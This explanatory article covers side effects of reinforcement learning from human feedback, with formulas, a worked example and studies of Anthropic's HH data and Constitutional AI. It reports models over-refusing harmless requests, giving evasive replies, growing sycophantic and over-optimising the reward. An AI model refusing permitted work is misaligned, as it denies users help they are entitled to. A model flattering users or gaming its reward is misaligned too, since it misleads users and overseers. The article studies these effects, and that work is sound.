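# Side effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, including over-sensitivity to particular topics

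## How preference training works and how it can overshoot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using human judgments of its output. People compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those marks, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Developers adopted the method because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both depend on it heavily.

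Tuning of this kind also causes *side effects*, which are changes in behaviour that its designers did not intend. One example is *over-sensitivity*, in which a model treats harmless content as harmful because of its topic or wording. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, reprints two cases from 2023 chat models. When a user asked one model how to kill a Linux process, the ordinary phrase for stopping a running program, it declined, saying it is wrong to terminate "any process or life form". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answered a similar question about Python processes with "I should not provide recommendations about harming processes or systems." Refusing harmless requests like these is called *over-refusal*.

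The usual measure of over-sensitivity is the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items that a model wrongly treats as harmful. A model that refuses 30 of 200 harmless questions has a false positive rate of 15%, regardless of how it handles harmful ones. A model that refuses everything catches every harmful request but has a false positive rate of 100%. If a model is over-sensitive to a particular topic, its false positive rate will be higher for harmless questions on that topic than for comparable harmless questions on other topics.

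### From text prediction to preference data

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because web pages contain both. All training after text prediction is called *post-training*, and it produces a *tuned model*. Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example replies, followed by preference training. Recent pipelines add further steps. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

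*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained the base model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 other prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply, and these pairs are the *preference data*.

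Raters' choices carry less information than one might expect. In *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert stresses that the "chosen" reply is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some projects asked raters how strongly they preferred one reply, on an eight-point scale, but then discarded the ratings of strength and trained only on which reply was preferred.

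A *reward model* turns the marks into scores. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, r. The link between scores and marks is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for two replies A and B to one prompt:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))], so only the difference between the two scores matters. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that raters will choose A about 82% of the time when A leads by 1.5 points. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the highest probability to the choices raters made.

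Reward models fit human preferences only roughly. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into groups and trained reward models on all but one group. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of the remaining group about 70% of the time.

### The penalty and the optimum

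In the next stage, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. InstructGPT's algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Reward alone would be a poor target, because *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best strategy would then be to put all probability on the top-scoring reply, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

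Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the starting behaviour. Write p₀ for the model at the start of preference training and p for the model during it. Training then tries to maximise

(average reward of p's replies) − β × KL(p, p₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] over replies y that the new model writes to a prompt x. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model favours replies that it used to give rarely. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. The lower β is, the further training can move the model from its starting point to increase reward.

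This problem has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The trained model's probability for each reply is the starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An inaccurate reward changes the probabilities in the same way as an accurate one.

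Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges this solution so that a reply's reward equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. That term cancels when two replies are compared, so developers can put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the preference data. In the ideal case, this reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model.

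### A worked example: killing a Python process

Take a base model that refuses the question "How do I kill a Python process?" 10% of the time and otherwise gives a helpful reply. Suppose, to keep things simple, that preference training starts from it directly. The reward model wrongly scores a refusal 1.5 points above a helpful reply. Since only the difference matters, let the helpful reply score 0 and the refusal 1.5. With β = 0.5:

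- Refusal: 0.10 × exp(1.5 / 0.5) = 0.10 × 20.09 = 2.009
- Helpful reply: 0.90 × exp(0 / 0.5) = 0.90 × 1 = 0.900
- New refusal rate: 2.009 / (2.009 + 0.900) = 0.69

So the refusal rate goes from 10% to about 69%. With β = 1 the multiplier is only exp(1.5) = 4.48, the refusal's weight is 0.448, and the new rate is 0.448 / 1.348, or about 33%. The same error has very different consequences depending on the price of moving:

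| β | exp(1.5/β) | Refusal rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.12 | 19% |
| 1 | 4.48 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20.09 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 403.4 | 98% |

Training with β = 0.5 stops at 69% refusals, even though refusals score higher, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. Refusing every time would earn the full 1.5 points of reward, but the penalty would be 0.5 × log(1/0.10), or 1.15, leaving 0.35. Staying at 10% incurs no penalty and earns 0.15. Refusing 69% of the time leaves about 0.53, the most that any refusal rate can achieve.

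Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule for any behaviour that a reply either shows or does not. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) If a share q of the starting model's replies are refusals, then

change in refusal rate = q(1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the refusals and m₀ is the average over all other replies. For the Python question with β = 0.5 this gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (20.09 − 1) / 2.909 = 0.59, the same jump from 10% to 69%.

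Because of the factor q(1 − q) in the rule, a reward error does the most harm where the starting model was already undecided. If the model had initially refused only 1% of the time, the same error at β = 0.5 would have raised the refusal rate to 17%. Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, extreme scores dominate them as β falls. A few refusals with extremely high scores can therefore raise the refusal rate even where the typical refusal scores below the typical helpful reply.

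These figures assume ideal training. PPO only approximates the optimum, and a real model has thousands of ways to phrase a refusal, each with its own score, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the percentage. The general problem is called over-optimisation. Lambert describes the reward model's score rising throughout training while the quality that users care about improves for a time and then declines. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of what users want.

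### Why the errors follow topics

A reward model that misjudges one question about Python tends to make the same mistake on related questions, because it learns from whatever distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones, and words are an easy way to tell them apart.

Suppose the preference data contain many requests for help with violence, and raters rightly reject the replies that give it. Those rejected replies often contain the word "kill". Suppose also that when only one reply in a pair contains the word, that reply loses 82% of the time. A reward model whose only input was the presence of this word would fit the data best by scoring replies that contain it lower by log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5 points. Any useful answer to the Python question has to mention the command `kill` or something close to it, but a refusal doesn't. The penalty is therefore enough to produce the error in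 the worked example, even though no rater marked down a reply about Python.

The penalty must depend on the reply. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so a score that depended only on the prompt would cancel out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty can apply to words in the reply, or to a combination of prompt and reply, such as helping when the prompt mentions killing.

The standard name for this is *shortcut learning*. *DynaCF* (2026) defines it as reliance on correlations that predict well in the training data but do not match the intended task. It lists length, formatting and markers of confidence among the usual shortcuts in reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) adds keywords, which reward models can favour regardless of quality. It also notes that limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward function from wrong ones that fit the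 data equally well.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. It analyses DPO in a simplified model where every reply has core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which do not. Training can pick up a spurious feature in two ways. The feature may appear more often in the winning or the losing replies, or it may correlate with a core feature and so help predict the preference. Both depend on the distribution the comparisons come from, so adding more comparisons from that distribution does not reduce the reliance on spurious features.

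Adding *ties* to the training data does help. A tie is a pair of equally good replies that differ only in the spurious feature, with the winner picked at random. In one test, Moya and colleagues took pairs in which the safer reply always won and inserted emojis, usually more of them into the safer reply. They trained a small Llama model on these pairs and tested it on pairs where the emoji pattern was reversed. With 500 randomly chosen ties added to the training data, the model picked the safer reply 59.3% of the time, and with 500 well-chosen ties, 68.4%. Because the researchers planted this cue, the figures don't show how strong such cues are in real preference data. Still, the model kept relying on emojis, which have nothing to do with safety, even though every pair contained a good safety signal.

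Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for refusals in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for accessing a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then reworded these harmless versions to move them progressively further from the originals. A Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused 4% of the harmless versions. After training on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful examples, it refused 71% of them and 45% of the most distant rewordings. This decline with distance is what one would expect if the model had linked refusal to the harmless parts of a harmful request as well as to the harm.

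### What it takes to blame RLHF

Xue and colleagues got that result with supervised fine-tuning, using no human comparisons of replies and no reward model. Anyone who used the finished model would probably have wrongly blamed "too much RLHF", the complaint that users of early chat models made about refusals.

Lambert warns against the same inference for the Linux and Python cases. The refusals came partly from how the companies deployed the models, including the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message). Many services also run separate safety filters that can intercept a request before it reaches the main model. Within the training itself, Lambert blames the method less than the data and the guidelines behind it, which reflected a choice about how to balance safety against usefulness.

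The term "RLHF" adds to the confusion because many papers use it for all of post-training. Even Rafailov and colleagues, in their summary of the RLHF pipeline, count supervised fine-tuning as its first phase. If a paper compares a base model with its chat version and reports an effect of RLHF, it has shown an effect of post-training. Identifying which part of post-training was responsible takes several kinds of evidence.

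The minimum test for a side effect of preference training is a *base–tuned comparison*, which compares the same model on the same task before and after the training. Comparing one company's chatbot with another company's base model mixes the effect of tuning with differences in size and training text. Ouyang and colleagues made a base–tuned comparison and found a side effect they called an "alignment tax". During preference training, the model fell behind GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training greatly reduced these declines, and labelers liked the replies just as well.

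Supervised fine-tuning therefore needs to be tested separately, and the evidence is a reason not to blame RLHF by default. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify the replies as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral share of its replies on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. Later preference training on two popular datasets changed little, in the researchers' judgment.

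Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training generally shifted models' stances only slightly, although on one dataset support on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under a variant of DPO. They attribute the generally small shifts to standard preference data, in which the winning and losing replies mostly differ in style and seldom in stance. When they built artificial pairs whose replies took opposite sides, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, while PPO still hardly moved it. So preference training can shift a model's stance a long way if the data contain the contrast and the algorithm responds to it. They also cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others, which reports that supervised fine-tuning is also the dominant influence on the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

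*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the replies used in supervised safety training into the refusal statement and the reasons that follow it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. In *Olmo 3*, supervised training on the preferred replies made the model worse on every task tested, but preference training with DPO on the same replies, paired with weaker ones, improved it. A developer who tested only supervised training or only preference training could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

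A difference in prompt format can look like an effect of training. Tuned models are trained to respond to requests, while base models are trained to continue documents, so the same question may be a fair test of only the tuned model. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a better prompt, which began with examples of instructions being followed, the figure dropped to 71%. The new prompt alone removed 14 of the 35 points by which InstructGPT had exceeded an even split. Bhatia and colleagues took a simpler precaution and added "Response:" after each question they gave their base models.

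The most telling evidence that a reward model drives a behaviour comes from a *dose-response check*. More pressure from the reward should produce more of the behaviour, and the reward scores should predict the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues tested this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model that had not yet gone through RLHF write N replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Supervised fine-tuning and prompt format were the same throughout, so neither can explain the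 difference.

Varying β also changes the strength of preference training, though with less consistent results. In the PPO runs of Bhatia and colleagues, a large β kept the model near its starting point and a small β let it drift further, as the formula predicts. They report the opposite for DPO. One possible reason is that β also scales the size of each DPO update, so a small β may mean less training in a run of fixed length.

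Outsiders can rarely run all of these checks. Comparing a base model with its tuned version requires only those two models, but the other checks require copies saved during training, a reward model, or the preference data. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) observed that developers had seldom released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

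## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings

In 2022 Anthropic released one of the first large sets of preference data meant to make models safer, usually called HH, for "helpful and harmless". The models Anthropic trained at the time are long obsolete, but researchers still use the data. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and over 500 public reward models trained on the dataset.

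*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the ratings. Raters chatted with a language model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked. For the helpfulness set, raters asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, a practice known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful reply; training then treated the other reply as the better one.

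Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It vetted them on the quality of their writing rather than their judgments of replies, and its own researchers later agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons.

The collection contains about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons come from the first round, when the only available model had not yet had preference training. More than 60% of the helpfulness comparisons come from later rounds with better models. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the rater had only the weakest preference, so the data contain no tied pairs, although Moya and colleagues found such pairs useful against spurious cues.

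### How the two aims conflicted

To measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from none to all. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse on the other kind than the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have systematically scored the wrong reply higher. When someone asks for help robbing a bank, for example, the more obliging reply is usually the more harmful one.

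Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may first classify the conversation and then score the reply by the matching standard. If so, over-refusal could result from misclassification. Replies to a harmless question that resembles a red-teaming conversation would be scored for harmlessness, and a refusal scores well by that standard.

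Anthropic also tried giving the scarcer harmlessness comparisons more weight in training. A weight of two or three gave better average accuracy than equal weights. A weight of ten lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but by 1.5% in the largest, which had 52 billion.

Many early versions of the language models trained on these rewards gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-teaming prompt. To learn when to use it, a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The KL penalty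 did little to restrain the models because its coefficient was 0.001, 250 times smaller than the lowest β in the Python example.

The rating procedure made this worse. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. But raters had always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply, so beyond the first turn the data contained hardly any examples of a good response to a harmful request. Models therefore learned what to avoid but little about what to do instead. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and Bai and colleagues advised others to have raters pick the best reply.

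### Constitutional AI

Later that year, Anthropic tried a different approach, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this evasiveness to raters rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests.

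Constitutional AI replaces the human harmlessness ratings with judgments by a language model, guided by 16 short written principles. It has two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-teaming prompt, criticises its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. It repeats this several times. Developers then fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
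2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and another model picks the better reply according to a principle. These choices take the place of the human harmlessness ratings in training a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. Anthropic used about 183,000 of these AI-made comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

The paper describes the resulting model as "virtually never evasive". However, Anthropic had also changed its test, telling raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older model used for comparison had learned from ratings collected without that instruction. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using AI judgments and how much came from asking for non-evasive replies. Training on human ratings collected with the new instruction might have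 produced a similar improvement.

There is some evidence that the old ratings pushed models towards evasion. Under the new instructions, the older model's harmlessness rating fell during the later stages of reinforcement learning, and the researchers suspect this was because it was becoming increasingly evasive.

Constitutional AI replaced the raters with an AI judge, but this did not remove the general problem of over-optimisation. With too much training, models became overly harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction seemed to help, as did treating the judge's choices as less certain.

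### An audit of the harmlessness data

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, went back to the human ratings and read them. They labelled about 4,200 conversations, a tenth of the harmlessness set, according to the reply that the raters' choices had marked as less harmful:

- In 11.8%, the reply was acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
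- In 44.5%, it was harmless only because the model had failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it.
- In 43.7%, it was itself harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

These labels are somewhat subjective. The researchers did the labelling themselves, with one person per conversation. When they relabelled 400 conversations, agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the overall proportions barely changed. A classifier trained on their labels gave similar results on the whole harmlessness set, but this adds little evidence because the classifier correctly classified only 52% of the acceptable replies.

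The failures make sense given how Anthropic collected the data. Raters were talking to an early model, and when it gave one toxic reply and one confused reply, the confused one was less harmful. But a model trained on such comparisons may learn that confusion is a good response to a sensitive question.

Reply length is another cue that a model could learn. The average lengths that Chehbouni and colleagues publish imply that preferred replies in the harmlessness set were shorter than rejected ones, at about 39 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 50. In the helpfulness set, preferred replies were longer, at 85 tokens compared with 77. A model could therefore learn to write short replies on some subjects and long ones on others without learning anything about harm.

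Helpfulness conversations were also often about cooking, history or holidays, while harmlessness conversations contained many slurs and much talk of crime. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in harmlessness prompts, and "old" and "young" more often in helpfulness prompts. These differences in subject and wording allow shortcut learning.

### Unequal refusals

Chehbouni and colleagues then tested whether models trained on the data link refusal to words for groups of people. They chose three older base models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, which had not had extensive safety training, so that they could attribute new refusals to the HH data. They trained each model separately on three versions of the dataset: the helpfulness conversations alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms. This filter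 removed about 4% of the training comparisons. They trained every model first with supervised fine-tuning on the winning replies, then with DPO.

The main test was XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that may look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. The researchers generated 25 replies to each question and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Each cell below gives the share of harmless questions refused (the false positive rate), then the share of harmful ones.

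| Model | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data caused both the wanted and the unwanted refusals. Many of them were worded as confusion. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset replied that it was sorry but did not understand the question, while the version trained only on helpfulness data answered it.

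In a second test, the researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 harmless questions about absurd forms of discrimination. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30% when the term was "young" and 20% when it was "older". The questions were otherwise the same, so the identity term must account for the gap.

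The uneven distribution of those terms in the data may not be the whole explanation. Removing conversations with identity terms lowered refusals for almost every group. But on XSTest it lowered GPT-2's refusals of harmful questions by 12 points and of harmless ones by 11, so part of the change was a general drop in refusing. Pythia's refusals of harmless questions rose slightly.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it, which already included the confused replies. The evidence is therefore stronger against the data than against RLHF as a method. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that, of 100 influential papers that cite the dataset, about half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They object that these papers tend to present the trade-off as a consequence of making models safer, when poor data may be the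 cause.

### Reward models trained on one aim

Experiments by Tanwar and Atanasova show that leaving out harmlessness ratings doesn't improve models, so the ratings don't simply make models worse. They trained 54 reward models on HH data, using six small base models, three random seeds, and either helpfulness data, harmlessness data, or both. They gave the reward models sets of replies and checked whether the correct reply got the highest score. The tests below use pairs of replies, so guessing would score 50%.

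| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question, should answer (XSTest) | 6% | 91% | 64% |
| Harmful question, should refuse (XSTest) | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 16% | 96% | 94% |
| Misleading replies, hand-written (LLMBar) | 65% | 21% | 21% |
| Misleading replies, from similar prompts (LLMBar) | 74% | 23% | 21% |

On XSTest, the models trained only on harmlessness were over-sensitive, as one would expect, and almost always preferred the refusal even when the question was harmless. The models trained only on helpfulness almost always preferred to answer, including when the question was harmful. The models trained on both were much better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, although the harmlessness data still lowered their score by 27 points on the questions that they should have answered.

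The results on LLMBar's adversarial tests are more surprising. These tests measure helpfulness and penalise replies that look helpful but are misleading or poor. The helpfulness-trained models preferred such replies more than three-quarters of the time, while the harmlessness-trained models usually chose the better one. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deception.

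A less flattering explanation also fits. Helpfulness training may teach a preference for elaborate, accommodating replies, and harmlessness training may teach the reverse. Harmlessness-trained models would then do well where the more attractive reply is wrong and badly where it is right. They scored only 16% on AlpacaEval, which fits this pattern, and the lengths of winning replies in the two halves of the dataset also support this explanation. Either way, each set teaches a crude preference that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and removing the harmlessness data would leave a reward model prone to rating plausible but bad answers highly.

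Models trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data did about as badly on the misleading replies as those trained on helpfulness data alone, perhaps because helpfulness comparisons make up nearly three-quarters of the dataset.

To find the cause, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons (individual computing units) most active for each aim. The two groups overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the unshared ones changed little. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the single-aim models into the mixed ones tended to push harmlessness results in opposite directions, which suggests that the two aims compete for the same parts of the network. The effect on helpfulness tasks was close to zero.

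They also report that switching off a model's harmlessness neurons improved its performance where it should answer, and take this as evidence that the neurons suppress helpfulness. But scores that had been near 0% or 100% mostly moved towards 50%, so the intervention may simply have made the reward model less decisive in general.

The conflict may also depend partly on model size. Tanwar and Atanasova's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models handled mixed data better. In SmolLM2, one of the two model families Tanwar and Atanasova tested, training on both aims lowered accuracy on unseen HH comparisons by about six points at 135 million parameters, but by only about one point at 1.7 billion. The other family, GPT-2, showed no such trend.

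## Changes in traits the ratings did not aim at

The raters for Anthropic's HH data judged how helpful or harmful a reply was. They were not asked whether it leaned left or kept a phone number private, but training on their choices can also change these traits.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured five such traits. They trained three Pythia base models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and the base model Llama-7B, each on about 100,000 HH comparisons. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, and the researchers then applied PPO and, separately, DPO. They tested the models before training, after fine-tuning and after preference training to distinguish the effects of each stage.

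The tests worked as follows:

- Toxicity: the model wrote five continuations for each of about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw offensive text. An automatic detector scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and the worst of the five counted.
- Stereotyping: the model was asked whether it agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements about 24 groups of people. The score is the share of "Yes" answers.
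- Machine ethics: the model read 983 short descriptions of wrong actions, such as peeking at another student's exam, and had to say whether each was morally wrong. The score is the share of "No" answers, so lower is better.
- Truthfulness: the model answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out false answers.
- Privacy: the prompt told the model that, for example, phone numbers were private, listed several people's numbers, and then asked for one of them. The score is the share of 1,800 such requests that the model fulfilled.

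The results below are averages over the four models, and the percentage changes are relative to the base model.

| Trait | Change from base model | Where it mostly arose |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Negligible | Slight rise in fine-tuning, then a fall under PPO and DPO |
| Stereotyping | Agreement up 150%, from below 0.4 to above 0.8 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Machine ethics | Missed wrongs down 31%, from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Fine-tuning, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
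| Truthfulness | Accuracy down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Leaks up 12% | PPO and DPO |

The two largest harms, more stereotyping and less truthfulness, came mainly from imitating the preferred replies. Only the privacy result came mainly from preference training.

The toxicity result shows why the two stages can change a trait in opposite directions. The detector rated 5.7% of the preferred replies in the training data as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the preferred replies, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO learn from the contrast within each pair, where the preferred reply is usually less toxic.

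### A tilt towards "Yes"

Li and colleagues suggest that the models became more sycophantic. HH data, especially the helpfulness half, rewards going along with the user, so a trained model is more likely to agree when a user presents a stereotype.

A simpler change, a greater tendency to say "Yes", would produce much the same scores without any change in the model's views about groups or morals. The model would look more prejudiced because every statement in the stereotyping test is prejudiced, so "Yes" is always the bad answer. It would also look more ethical, since every action in the ethics test is wrong and "Yes" is always the good answer there.

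An earlier preprint with the same title, by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), gives figures for each model that can be used to check this. The table shows these figures converted into the share of "Yes" answers on each test.

| Stage | Pythia 2.8B, stereotypes | Pythia 2.8B, wrong actions | Pythia 6.9B, stereotypes | Pythia 6.9B, wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25% | 3% | 38% | 62% |
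| Fine-tuned | 91% | 52% | 86% | 79% |
| PPO | 100% | 79% | 100% | 80% |
| DPO | 75% | 2% | 80% | 46% |

Fine-tuning and PPO raised the share of "Yes" answers on both tests, as a general tendency to answer "Yes" would. After PPO, both models agreed with all 1,152 statements, which looks more like a fixed habit of answering than a set of beliefs about 24 different groups. DPO doesn't fit this explanation, because it made the models agree with far more stereotypes but not condemn more wrong actions, and the larger model condemned fewer. A tendency to answer "Yes" therefore probably explains part of PPO's effect, but it can't explain all the results. Adding morally acceptable actions to the ethics test would help settle this, because a model that merely tended to answer "Yes" would condemn those too.

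The wording of the system prompt also had a large effect. The figures above come from runs in which it told the model to align with human morals. When it instead invited biased and disrespectful language, the untrained 6.9B model agreed with 99.5% of the stereotypes, up from 37.5%, which was a larger change than fine-tuning produced.

A problem with the privacy test is that the user supplies the phone numbers and then asks for one back, so the model reveals nothing the user did not already have. The test measures whether the model puts an instruction to keep something private ahead of a later request. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that training on preference data makes a model more likely to comply with the latest request without teaching it why privacy matters.

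The DPO results also differ between the two versions of the study. In the preprint, DPO worsened the ethics score and reduced privacy leaks, from 82.4% to 16.5% in the 2.8B model. In the final version, it improved the ethics score and increased privacy leaks. The researchers had changed how they scored yes-or-no questions, from comparing the probabilities of the two words to reading the generated answer. That might explain the ethics reversal, but both versions scored privacy from generated text, so something about the training probably changed as well. The DPO results are less reliable than the PPO results, which kept the same direction in both versions on every trait except toxicity.

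### Tracing the changes to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which training examples were responsible. Removing each example and retraining would be far too expensive, so they used *influence functions*, which estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example z and a test example z′, the estimate is

influence = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

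L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes as the model's parameters change. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far a given push moves each parameter. If z and z′ push the parameters in similar directions, giving more weight to z lowers the loss on z′.

For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to compute, so the researchers used an approximation called DataInf and compressed each model's changes into a much smaller set of numbers. Their test examples were the model's own answers before and after a training stage. For fine-tuning and DPO, they used the loss from that stage. PPO has no comparable loss over the preference pairs, so they analysed the reward model instead. They flipped the sign, so that a positive *contribution score* means an example pushed the model towards the change they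 observed, and scaled the scores between −1 and 1.

In one high-scoring example for stereotyping, the user begins by asking whether blonde people are really dumb, and the preferred reply opens, "Some stereotypes are well-founded, others are not." In Llama-7B, the average contribution to stereotyping was 0.115 for fine-tuning, 0.044 for PPO and 0.027 for DPO. The order was reversed for privacy, with 0.042 for fine-tuning, 0.060 for PPO and 0.074 for DPO. Both patterns are consistent with the benchmark results.

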